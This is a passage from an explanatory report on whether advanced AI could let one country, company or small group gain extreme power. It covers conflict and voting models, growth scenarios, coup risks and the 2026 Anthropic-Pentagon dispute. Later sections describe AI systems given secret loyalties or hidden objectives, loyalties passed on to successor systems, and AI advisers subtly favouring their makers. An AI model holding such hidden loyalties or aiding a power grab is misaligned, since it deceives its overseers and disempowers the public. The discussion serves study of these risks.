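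High decisiveness also helps the richer side. If *m* is 5, the two sides split the output equally only until the richer one has more than 58 percent of the resources, and a side with 75 percent gets about 83 percent of the output. Its lead may keep growing over many rounds, since the winner of one contest has more to spend on the next. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, expects one side to become dominant in the long run unless decisiveness is fairly low. But the poorer side still has an incentive to arm when the sides look ahead. In a model by Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin (2022), the prospect of a future conflict leads the country with less wealth to take advantage of its larger rival's more prudent behaviour.

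The paradox also depends on the assumption that all output can be seized. A rich country that can protect its factories keeps what it makes, however heavily its neighbour arms. The model also assumes that both sides get equally good weapons for their money. If two sides have equal resources and *m* is 1, but one is four times as productive in making civilian goods, the more productive side buys half as many arms as its rival and wins only a third of the time. An AI boom that raised only civilian output could therefore weaken a country's military position. But the same technology would probably improve its weapons too, and a large enough improvement would reverse the result.

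### Majorities and voting power

Some decisions are made by vote rather than force, and a majority then decides the whole outcome. In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed measuring power in such cases by counting the winning coalitions in which each member is critical, meaning that the coalition would lose if that member left. A member's power is its count divided by the total of all members' counts.

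Suppose the four actors A, B, C and D hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the votes, and a decision requires more than 50 percent.

| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 70 | A, B |
| A, C | 60 | A, C |
| A, B, C | 90 | A |
| A, B, D | 80 | A, B |
| A, C, D | 70 | A, C |
| B, C, D | 60 | B, C, D |
| A, B, C, D | 100 | none |

A is critical five times, B and C three times each, and D once, so their shares of power are 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12. B has 50% more votes than C but the same power, because each can form a majority with A alone, and without A each needs both of the other members.

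A small shift in votes can have a large effect on power. If A loses two points, and B and C gain one each, the votes become 38, 31, 21 and 10. B and C can now form a majority by themselves, so A, B and C each have a third of the power and D has none, though D's votes haven't changed. One town on the county board of Nassau, New York, which Banzhaf studied, was in D's position. It had 21 of the 115 votes but could never change a result.

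Under simple majority rule, an actor with more than 50 percent of the votes has all the power, because it always wins and no other actor's vote can change the outcome. Below that, an actor's power depends on how the other votes are divided. An actor with 25 percent has no power if another actor has 51 percent, but it has about 90 percent of the power if the remaining votes belong to 75 actors with 1 percent each. If decisions require a two-thirds majority instead, an actor with 52 percent can block any decision but can't make one alone.

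Banzhaf's measure of voting power treats every coalition as equally likely, which is rarely true of states or firms. It also assumes that the losers obey the result. Few global institutions have the authority to bind the losers, and none allocates votes in proportion to computing capacity or GDP.

### Balancing against the largest actor

Where there is no binding vote, the smaller actors can stop the largest only by acting together. Balance-of-power theorists such as Kenneth Waltz expect smaller states to do this because the strongest state is the most able to conquer the rest. European states formed such coalitions against Napoleon's France and against Germany in both world wars.

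Under Lanchester's square law, the outcome can depend on whether A's rivals fight at the same time. With fighters of equal quality, A's 40 units could defeat B's 30, then C's 20, then D's 10, and still have about 14 left, because 40² is more than 30² + 20² + 10². If B, C and D fight together, their 60 units defeat A and about 45 survive. B and C could also defeat A without D, since they have 50 units between them.

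An analyst can extend Tullock's formula to several contestants by dividing each side's *x*^*m* by the sum of *x*^*m* for all sides. *Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) shows that this type of formula assumes independence from irrelevant alternatives, which in a conflict means that the odds between two sides don't depend on anyone else's arms. Allies violate this assumption, so the analyst has to decide who will join whom before using the formula.

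Coalitions often fail because each member would like the others to contribute instead. With an *m* of 2, A has a 31 percent chance against B, C and D if they contribute everything they have, and a 64 percent chance if they contribute only half. Jia and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which people made less effort as members of a group than when they competed alone. Allies may also quarrel over the prize. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, a single group of everyone would be most efficient if its members could commit in advance to a way of sharing. It generally isn't the most efficient when they can't commit and managing their disputes takes a lot of resources.

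The strongest actor can exploit these difficulties. In ancient China, the state of Qin used diplomacy and bribes to break up the alliances against it, then conquered its six main rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BCE. States also do not always try to ally against the strongest power. Jack Levy and William Thompson found in 2010 that European powers had tended to ally against the strongest land power but not against the strongest sea power, which was less able to invade them. This may help explain why so few states allied against the United States after 1991.

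Shares alone therefore aren't enough to predict whether a coalition will form. Stephen Walt argued in 1987 that states balance against threats, which depend on distance, offensive weapons and apparent intentions as well as power. Two worlds with the same 40-30-20-10 split could have opposite alliances if A were a distant trading partner in one and an aggressive neighbour in the other. Some coalition members also contribute more than their share suggests, as the Netherlands would if the coalition wanted to restrict a rival's supply of chipmaking machines. Balancing also takes time, so an AI developer that kept its best systems secret could gain a large lead before others knew they had a reason to unite.

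### Nuclear weapons as a veto

A state with a tiny share of the world's resources can still deter conquest if an attacker would expect to lose more than it gained. Suppose an attacker would gain 1 unit by taking over a country and lose 20 if nuclear retaliation destroyed its largest cities. Even if the attacker were certain to win the war, it would gain on average only if the chance of retaliation were below 5 percent. The attacker's share of world power affects this calculation only through its ability to prevent retaliation.

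Preventing retaliation is very hard. If 100 warheads survive a first strike and defences have a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, the chance that none gets through is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. To raise that to 95 percent, the defences would need a 99.95 percent chance of stopping each warhead. This assumes the interceptions are independent. A flaw shared by the missiles would help the attacker, while a flaw shared by the defences would help the retaliating state.

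North Korea produces well under 0.1 percent of world output, but its several dozen warheads make an invasion extremely dangerous. The warheads have not ended sanctions or given North Korea much influence over distant events. Nuclear weapons give a state a veto over a few extreme outcomes, but they don't always deter smaller attacks. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 even though Britain had nuclear weapons, because a nuclear response over the islands wasn't credible.

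Advanced AI could weaken this veto by making nuclear forces easier to find or disable. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and more accurate missiles were already making arsenals more vulnerable. AI systems might combine satellite, radar and sonar data to track mobile launchers and submarines, break into command networks, or guide large numbers of cheap interceptors. If AI also sped up industrial production, the leader could build such systems on a scale no rival could match.

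The counterarguments are strong. An attacker would have to find almost every weapon at the same moment and could not test the whole plan in advance. Its target could respond with decoys, more launchers and more warheads, and use its own AI to hide its weapons. Submarines would remain difficult to track because light and radio waves travel only short distances through seawater. A state that feared losing its arsenal might also prepare to launch on warning, which would make trying to disarm it riskier for everyone.

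How long a lead lasts probably matters more for deterrence than how large it is. Sensors and interceptors take years to build and deploy, so at the present pace of production, a lead of six or seven months in AI models would not be enough to undermine it. A lead of several years, or AI that greatly shortened construction times, would be a much more serious threat. Even a secure arsenal offers little protection against economic dependence or a seizure of power from within.

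### What a given share implies

The table compares four shares under these models. Except in the voting row, it assumes that everyone else acts as a single opponent.

| Model | 25% | 50% | 75% | 99% | Deciding assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tullock, *m* = 1 | 25% chance of winning | 50% | 75% | 99% | luck matters a great deal |
| Tullock, *m* = 5 | 0.4% chance of winning | 50% | 99.6% | almost 100% | resources matter far more than luck |
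| Lanchester's square law | certain defeat | draw | victory, with 6% of its force lost | victory, with almost no losses | all forces can reach each other and are equally good |
| Paradox of power, *m* = 1 | 50% of output | 50% | 50% | 90% | all output is open to seizure |
| Majority vote | from none to most of the power | can block, but needs a partner to win | all the power | all the power | losers obey the result |
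| Nuclear deterrence | can't safely conquer a nuclear state | same | same | same | enough weapons survive a first strike |

Fifty percent is a natural threshold for control only when the rest of the world unites or a majority vote is binding. If the others stay divided, a much smaller share may be enough. With an *m* of 5, A's 40 percent share gives it a 79 percent chance of winning a four-way contest against B, C and D, but only a 12 percent chance if those three unite. If the others have a secure nuclear deterrent, even 99 percent isn't enough for conquest.

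## Growth models: could one country or company come to produce almost everything?

Models of conflict take each side's resources as given, but an actor can raise its share of world output without fighting, by growing faster than the rest of the world. No state has produced more than about a third of world output in the past two centuries. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI, published Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* in 2025. Davidson argues that advanced AI could allow a leading country, or a bloc of allies, to produce almost all of the world's output. He calls the essay speculative and deliberately leaves out the possibility that other states would use force to stop the leader.

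### How growth changes shares

When all economies grow at the same constant rate, their shares don't change. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one. If both grow at 3 percent a year for a century, each becomes 19 times as large and the ratio is still about eight.

Shares do change if larger economies grow faster than smaller ones. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

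*Y* = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting size, *t* is the time in years and *k* is a constant. An economy on this path grows at a rate of *k* × *Y*, so its growth speeds up as it gets larger. Suppose a leader starts at 60, a follower starts at 40 and *k* is 0.001. The leader's initial growth rate is 6 percent a year and the follower's is 4 percent.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
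|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The follower stays about eight years behind the leader on the same path, but the leader grows far more in its latest eight years than it did in its first eight. Just before year 17, the equation gives the leader infinite output. That is impossible, so the equation can describe growth only until energy, land or materials run short.

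Davidson notes that output would have to double every couple of years for a leader to end up with nearly everything. At today's growth rate of about 3 percent, an economy that is 50 percent larger than another is 14 years ahead of it. If output later doubles every two years, the same 14-year lead equals seven doublings. The leader is then 128 times as large and has 99 percent of the two economies' combined output.

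### Why AI might speed up growth

Today an economy can build more machines quickly, but it can't quickly produce more people to work with them, so each extra machine adds less output than the one before. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, would remove part of this limit, and robots that could do physical work would remove most of the rest. An economy could then invest its output in more chips and robots, which would produce more output to invest.

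This feedback alone doesn't make growth accelerate. If robots of a fixed design build more robots, the economy may grow very fast, but at a constant rate. Growth accelerates only if the machines also keep improving, and improve faster as the economy grows because a larger economy has more AI researchers and more production experience.

A more general version of Davidson's equation shows how much depends on this link between size and growth:

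Growth rate = *k* × *Y*^*b*

Setting *b* to 1 gives Davidson's equation, while at 0 size has no effect on growth and shares stay fixed. If *b* is 0.5 and the initial growth rate is still 6 percent, the leader has 67 percent of the output after 16 years, compared with 93 percent when *b* is 1, and takes about 30 years to reach 93 percent. Diminishing returns to research would lower *b*, because each improvement would take more effort than the last.

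Economists disagree about whether AI will remove the limits on growth. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) distinguishes AI that works as a tool from AI that can replace human thought entirely. If AI is a tool, the scarcity of human thinking still limits output. If AI can replace human thought, growth probably accelerates, and physical capital such as factories and power stations becomes the bottleneck. The paper also considers a case in which the proceeds go to the AI systems instead of their human owners, and AI's share of the economy keeps growing.

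### Trade and the 50 percent threshold

Davidson's equation assumes that each economy grows on its own, but countries trade. If all countries trade freely and share their technology, growth depends on the size of the whole trading system. Every country can then grow at the same rate, which would keep its share of world output fixed.

Davidson concludes that a country or bloc that stops trading with the rest of the world can pull ahead only if it starts with more than 50 percent of world output. Suppose the United States, with about 25 percent, stopped trading while everyone else continued to trade with each other. With *k* at 0.001, its share would fall to 10 percent in ten years. A country or bloc with more than 50 percent wouldn't have to stop trading, because threatening to do so would let it insist on terms that preserved its lead.

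Davidson counts the United States and its allies as already having more than half of world output. At market exchange rates, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia do have slightly over 50 percent. At purchasing power parity, they fall well short of half. The United States has about 15 percent, and Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together have less than 10 percent. The European Union had 14 percent in 2025, down from 27 percent in 1980, according to the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). Purchasing power parity is arguably the better measure here, since most of the labour and materials for new factories would be domestic.

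### The cost of cutting off trade

No country makes everything its economy needs to grow. To produce advanced chips alone, for example, the United States would have to reproduce ASML's knowledge of lithography. Davidson accepts that a sudden break in trade would be expensive, and supposes that it might cut every country's output to a third. Each country's share of world output would then stay the same, and a leader with more than half could still outgrow the others.

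Equal losses are a convenient assumption. If a leader with 55 percent of world output lost two thirds of its output and the rest of the world lost only half, the leader's share would fall to 45 percent, below the threshold. Davidson thinks it more plausible that the leader would decouple gradually, so that its output kept rising but more slowly than it could have.

The economic loss also matters less when growth is fast. An economy that has fallen to a third of its former size needs 37 years to recover at 3 percent growth a year, but only 19 months if it doubles every year. A government that expected such fast growth might accept the loss, but one that expected ordinary growth almost certainly would not.

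### The comparison with industrial Britain

Davidson thinks the United States could pass 50 percent of world output by itself, and cites Britain, whose share rose eightfold, from about 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. Multiplying America's 25 percent share by eight would give 200 percent, so he instead multiplies the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's. That ratio is now 1 to 3, and an eightfold increase makes it 8 to 3, which is a share of 73 percent. For China, starting at 20 percent, the same method gives 67 percent.

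The arithmetic is right, but four centuries of change is a lot to attribute to the Industrial Revolution, which began in the second half of the eighteenth century. The table shows the same calculation for other periods, using Angus Maddison's estimates for the two shorter ones.

| Period | Britain's share of world output | Increase in its ratio to the rest | Implied American share |
|---|---|---|---|
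| 1500 to 1900 | 1% to 8% | 8.6 times | 74% |
| 1700 to 1870 | 2.9% to 9.0% | 3.3 times | 52% |
| 1820 to 1870 | 5.2% to 9.0% | 1.8 times | 38% |

The period from 1700 to 1870 covers all of Britain's early industrial lead and takes the United States only just past the threshold. Much of the rise before 1700 came from population, trade and farming rather than new machinery. Britain's share of world output fell after 1870 as Germany, the United States and others industrialised.

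The comparison is therefore weak evidence either way on whether the United States would pass 50 percent. AI might increase a leader's output far more than steam did, because a country with AI could in effect manufacture workers, which Britain could not do.

### Technological diffusion

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that countries behind the leader can copy its technology. Discovery is slow and expensive, and a follower can skip much of it. Japan, South Korea and China grew much faster than the United States for decades in the twentieth century by adopting methods that already existed.

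AI has spread in the same way. Davidson thinks OpenAI made systems like its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing o1 with a graph of its performance. A company that sells access to a model also gives its rivals answers to train on. Chips and robots are even harder to protect, because a buyer can take them apart.

The leader's companies would have strong reasons to spread the technology. AGI would provide a huge amount of cognitive work, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials would still be in other countries. In Davidson's example, German workers follow instructions from American AI systems to build better robots with German machines. Those robots then help build more robots in Germany. Competition among American AI companies would lower the price of their services, which could leave German firms with most of the gain.

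A factory could also be in one country and owned by a company in another, as happens with AI chips. The robots' output would be part of Germany's GDP and the German government could tax it, but an American company might own the factory or take much of the profit. Davidson leaves open whether American companies could eventually buy most of the world's physical capital this way.

To prevent diffusion, the American government would have to stop its companies from making some of their most profitable sales. This would make the country poorer at first in exchange for a larger share of world output later. Davidson doubts that a democracy would do this to other democracies. In his Forethought essay, he considers it more likely that a small group would seize power and use obedient AI systems to control trade, or that the United States and its allies would extend their present chip controls to outgrow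 authoritarian countries.

### How long a delay the leader needs

Suppose two countries are the same size and follow the same growth path, but one is a fixed time behind because it copies the other's technology. The leader's advantage in output is then the amount an economy grows during that delay, so each country's share depends on how long diffusion takes and how fast economies grow.

| Growth of both economies | Leader's share with a 6-month delay | 2-year delay | 10-year delay |
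|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 50% | 51% | 57% |
| 18% a year | 52% | 58% | 84% |
| Doubling every year | 59% | 80% | 99.9% |
| Doubling every month | 98% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on the AI 2027 scenario, argues that the world could end up in the bottom row. Human engineers need months or years to reverse-engineer a product and start producing it themselves. If AI makes the leader's progress 100 times as fast and the followers still work at human speed, whatever they copy will be obsolete. A lead of six months would be worth 50 years of ordinary progress. He also expects fewer leaks, because few humans would know the leader's secrets. He thinks that China, or perhaps even Israel, could outgrow the rest of the world with such a lead if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

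Davidson replies that the followers would have AI too. If AI speeds up invention a hundredfold, it should speed up copying by about as much, since a copier does similar work and starts with more clues. He concedes that a six-month gap could be enormous while AI software is improving at its fastest. But software progress must eventually slow, and the followers would then get AI of about the same quality. He also expects that firms such as ASML could demand a large share of the gains, because even a superintelligent competitor would need many months to replace them.

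Kokotajlo and Davidson mainly disagree about how long the industrial phase would take compared with the leader's head start in AI. Kokotajlo accepts that followers could probably nearly catch up if factories and robots took many years to multiply, while Davidson accepts that a leader which gained more than half of the world's useful physical capital during its head start could keep it. Present data can't settle this, because nobody has built robots that can reproduce themselves.

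### Whether exclusion would set a precedent

A bloc that outgrew everyone else might then split, with some members outgrowing the rest. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of world output. If 51 of them form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on until very few are left. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

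He doesn't think this problem would stop every bloc. Some members might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. A shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and AI might make it possible to enforce a promise never to split. The problem is smallest for a single country, whose government can prevent half its economy from breaking away. That last reply assumes the government is still stronger than its largest companies, which would be less certain if one of them supplied most of the country's labour.

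### Resources in space

A leader could also increase its share by taking resources that nobody owns. The largest is sunlight, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. An economy that collected the rest, and found enough materials to use it, might be a billion times as large as today's.

When the new resources are that much larger than the old ones, an actor's share of the old ones hardly affects its share of the total. Suppose the Earth's economy is worth 1 unit and the resources in space are worth 100. A country with 60 percent of the Earth's economy that takes 60 percent of space still has 60 percent of the total. If it takes 90 percent of space, it has about 90 percent of the total. A country that started with only 5 percent of the Earth's economy and took 90 percent of space would have 89 percent.

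Davidson doesn't know whether space would go mostly to whoever arrives first. Self-replicating equipment is one reason it might. If the machines double every year, a five-year head start gives the leader 32 times as much equipment as the next arrival. But other countries might try to stop the leader, or negotiate a division of space before anyone left. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory in space, but states disagree about how far it restricts the use of resources there.

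Even if the solar system's resources were divided in proportion to economic output, a temporary lead could become permanent. If the leader has 90 percent of world output only because its technology is better, the others will catch up as technology approaches its limits. But if it claims 90 percent of the solar system while it is ahead, it will still have those resources when everyone's technology is equally good.

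### Whether one company could do it

In his Forethought essay, Davidson considers it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its own research before anyone else, then buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. It would then control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, because AI would do far more thinking than people.

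The company would also need more than half of the world's physical capital, which Davidson puts at about $400 trillion, or four years of world output. No company could buy that much. He supposes instead that the company acquires $1 trillion of machinery that can reproduce itself and has nine months before a competitor catches up. If the machinery doubles every month, it will be worth $1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion by then.

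The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Company's capital after nine months | Share of the world's capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 56% |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 5% |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 2% |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 0.4% |

These shares assume that the rest of the world's capital stays at $400 trillion. The initial $1 trillion is also generous, since the whole world was spending about that much a year on AI chips and data centres in 2026.

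Davidson originally bet against such fast doubling because he expected physical capital to take about a year to double just after AGI. He later added a note to the essay saying that AGI was the wrong starting point. The company could design much better machines by the end of a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software. This made the company case more plausible to him, though he has said he would still bet against it.

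A company would find it easier than a country to stop its technology from spreading, because it can decide as a single organisation which products to sell and which to keep for itself. But it would need its government to give permission, or at least not to intervene, while it built an industrial base larger than the government's own.

### What most economists expect

Most economists don't expect growth to accelerate nearly enough for one country or company to come to produce almost everything. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and members of the public about the American economy. The median forecast in every group was 2.5 percent annual growth, compared with official and private baselines of around 2 percent.

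The survey also asked about a scenario in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance, according to the institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that, if it happened, the median economist expected growth of 3.5 percent a year by 2050 and the median AI expert 5.3 percent. If the United States started with 25 percent of world output and the rest of the world grew at 2.5 percent a year, the U.S. share after 25 years would be 30 percent at the economists' rate and 40 percent at the AI experts' rate.

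The experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not about how capable AI would become. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives a common sceptical argument that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) traces the wide range of forecasts to different assumptions about which tasks AI can do, how much those tasks depend on others that it can't do, how fast it spreads and whether it speeds up innovation.

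The Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI could cause a second Great Divergence, like the one in which industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. It collects estimates of how much AI will add to GDP. The last column of the table below adds a calculation of the American share of world GDP, starting from 25 percent, if the United States got the whole benefit.

| Estimate | Effect on GDP | American share |
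|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.9 to 1.6% higher after 10 years | 25% |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 7% higher after 10 years | 26% |
| Alonso and colleagues, 2022 | 4.7 to 19.5% higher in the long run | 26 to 28% |
| Aldasoro and colleagues, 2024 | 20 to 45% higher after 10 years | 29 to 33% |
| Hanson, 2001 | growth of at least 45% a year | 91% after 10 years, if the rest of the world grows at 3% |

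Every estimate except Hanson's is for a one-time rise in the level of GDP, and none of those rises would bring the United States close to half of world output. Hanson estimates a growth rate for an economy in which machines can do all human work. At that rate, the United States would pass 50 percent in just over three years if other countries didn't keep up. It would take just under five years at 30 percent a year, the rate Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested and the fastest scenario in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026).

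The Council considers the lowest estimates nearly ruled out, because AI investment alone raised American GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025. This is unconvincing because spending on data centres counts towards GDP while companies are building them, whether or not the AI later makes anyone more productive. The paper also promotes the administration's policies, so its optimism about American leadership deserves some caution. It explicitly leaves AGI out of its analysis, so it does not contradict Davidson, whose argument concerns an economy that AGI has transformed.

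### Late adoption

Some economists who take rapid growth seriously expect many countries to fall behind because they adopt AI late. Automation saves less money where wages are low. A robot that costs $30,000 a year is worth using if it replaces a worker who earns $60,000, but not one who earns $5,000. Poorer countries also have less capital, less reliable electricity and fewer firms that could use the technology.

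The historical evidence supports this only in part. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries over about two centuries. They found that new technologies now reach poor countries much sooner, and that the internet reached them only about six years after it reached rich ones. But the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively they use a technology after it arrives has widened, and intensity of use matters more for output than when the technology arrives.

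Early data on AI show a similar pattern. Anthropic (2025) found that use of its Claude models rises strongly with a country's income. Singapore's use of Claude is 4.6 times what would be expected from its population. Anthropic warns that AI could reverse the recent convergence between rich and poor countries. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) combines estimates of which occupations AI affects with data on each country's occupations, and also finds large differences between countries. Use is still much less concentrated than computing power. The United States accounts for only 19 percent of ChatGPT traffic, according to the Council of Economic Advisers, and middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024.

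If a fully automated economy grew at 18 percent a year, as in a 2024 model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, a country that automated ten years late would have about a fifth of the output it would have had without the delay. Such delays in poor countries would be terrible for the people there, but would not by themselves give one country most of the world's output. Low- and middle-income countries other than China produce about a fifth of the world total at market exchange rates. If their output became negligible and the remaining countries' shares stayed in proportion to one another, the American share would rise only from 25 to about 31 percent.

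The largest share therefore depends mostly on the delay between the leader and the other big economies. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) models the United States and China directly by simulating many interacting firms and workers. In its simulations, the United States stays ahead while AI assists people, but China could catch up once AI can work independently, because the number of AI agents then matters more, and China's number grows quickly. That growth would require chips, and China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute.

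Among countries that build advanced models, the delays are short. A Microsoft report that the Council cites found that seven countries had a model among the world's top 200 in late 2025, and the furthest behind, Israel, trailed the United States by 11 months. At ordinary growth rates, an 11-month delay has almost no effect on shares of output. The same delay would be decisive if economies doubled every month and followers were as slow to build robots and factories as they are to match the best AI models.

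## Scenarios and expert judgement: who would hold power after advanced AI

A share of world output doesn't show who controls the country or company that holds it. A country producing most of the world's output could be a democracy or a dictatorship, and a company could answer to its shareholders, its board or only its chief executive. Nobody can yet observe who would be in control after advanced AI, so researchers rely on scenarios, philosophical arguments and surveys of expert opinion.

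### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers who will fight, officials who will collect taxes and workers who will produce something to tax. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* that AI could remove this need. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. Anyone who wants to act on that scale has to convince many people that the project is at least acceptable. A small group with a large enough AI workforce could do it without their agreement.

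A plot can be much less likely to succeed if it needs many people. Suppose it fails if any participant refuses or reports it, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of doing so. A plot that needs 10 people then has a 90 percent chance of holding together, one that needs 100 has a 37 percent chance, and one that needs 1,000 has a 0.004 percent chance. Real participants influence one another, so large plots are more likely to hold together than these figures suggest.

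Copies of an AI model, however, tend to respond alike. If the model obeys an illegal order, a million copies probably will too, but they may all refuse if its developer has trained it to, which no human army can be relied on to do. The number of participants therefore matters less than who decides how to train the model.

Small groups have seized states without AI. Hadshar cites coups by 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and 10 in Ghana. They succeeded because other forces didn't intervene, out of fear, confusion or indifference. The Gabon coup then failed within days, when French troops intervened and restored the president. AI could help plotters confuse or outmanoeuvre those who might stop them, but it could also help the defenders.

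Ordinary people would also lose their bargaining power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes labour as something valuable that nobody can take from people. They can strike, resign or refuse to serve, but this gives them little leverage if machines do the work. Her argument depends on AI eventually doing most or all human work, and she says that if AI stopped improving now, she would worry only about a moderate concentration of power.

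### Acquiring power, using it and keeping it

Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration by three conditions:

1. AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power.
2. The actor uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people.
3. The result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

The definition doesn't set a minimum share of world power. A bloc with 80 percent of world output wouldn't meet it if most people kept a real say in how they lived. A group with much less might meet it if everyone else were divided. Even ignoring the AI requirement, the East India Company would have failed two of the conditions, because it ruled about a fifth of humanity rather than a majority and Parliament could end its rule.

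Stead and Hobbs think AI could make power harder to dislodge by weakening what has removed rulers in the past. Generals and ministers can turn on a leader, but a leader with loyal AI systems might not need them. Populations can rebel, but they have less leverage if the army and the economy run without them. A foreign rival can win a war or do better, unless the regime's AI lead keeps growing. Leaders also die and their successors change course, but AI systems could go on enforcing a dead leader's values.

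Hadshar describes three routes to extreme concentration, which she expects to reinforce one another. The first is a power grab, in which someone uses AI to take over an existing institution. *AI-Enabled Coups*, which she wrote with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, identifies three sources of this risk. Leaders could build AI systems that are openly loyal to them rather than to the law. Someone at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, and those systems might pass it on to others they help build. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or hacking.

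Secret loyalties are the most speculative of these. Researchers have trained models with hidden objectives, but so far only crude ones that are easy to detect. Auditors can test a model in many situations, inspect its internal workings and search its training data for signs of tampering. Hadshar worries that auditors may not get the access they need for this, or may have much weaker AI than the company they are checking.

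Her second route is economic. One actor could outgrow everyone else, or governments could come to depend on AI companies for most of their revenue and so have less reason to serve their citizens. In the third, people could become less able to understand what is happening and organise against it, for example because AI advisers subtly favour the companies that built them or because events move too fast to follow.

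Hadshar's fictional scenario combines the routes. An American company called Apex AI gets three of the nine seats on a government council that directs all American AI development. It also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers, so it controls the information the other members base their votes on. When the president tries to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60 percent of the compute used for American AI, the council's models predict economic collapse if the merger is blocked, and the attempt fails.

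The scenario shows that formal votes can be a poor measure of control, but it can't show how likely such an outcome is. Hadshar calls it highly stylised and says the experts she consulted disagree about which route matters most. She also lists reasons power might stay distributed. AI progress could level off, competition could give everyone access to similar models, and voters, courts and journalists would try to keep the power they have.

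### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government fought openly over who controls Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of War, or Pentagon, in July 2025. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. The Pentagon then asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

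According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the Pentagon held that it must be free to use technology it has acquired for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate military operations. A democratic argument for this view is that voters can remove a government but not a company's managers.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the military, not private firms, must make operational decisions. He said the two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, and that today's AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. There is also a democratic argument for Anthropic's position, since a government that can watch everyone and fight without soldiers has less need of its citizens'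 consent, and the law may not yet forbid everything that AI makes possible.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries, and barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The lost contract was worth less than 0.3 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue that September. The greater threat was to its business with the many companies that also work for the Pentagon.

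Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that one designation was illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. The law in that case defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she found that it didn't cover a company openly enforcing a contract's terms.

In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, and the majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority reasoned that a critical defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". It also rejected the claim of retaliation, finding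 that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

In October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a prediction.

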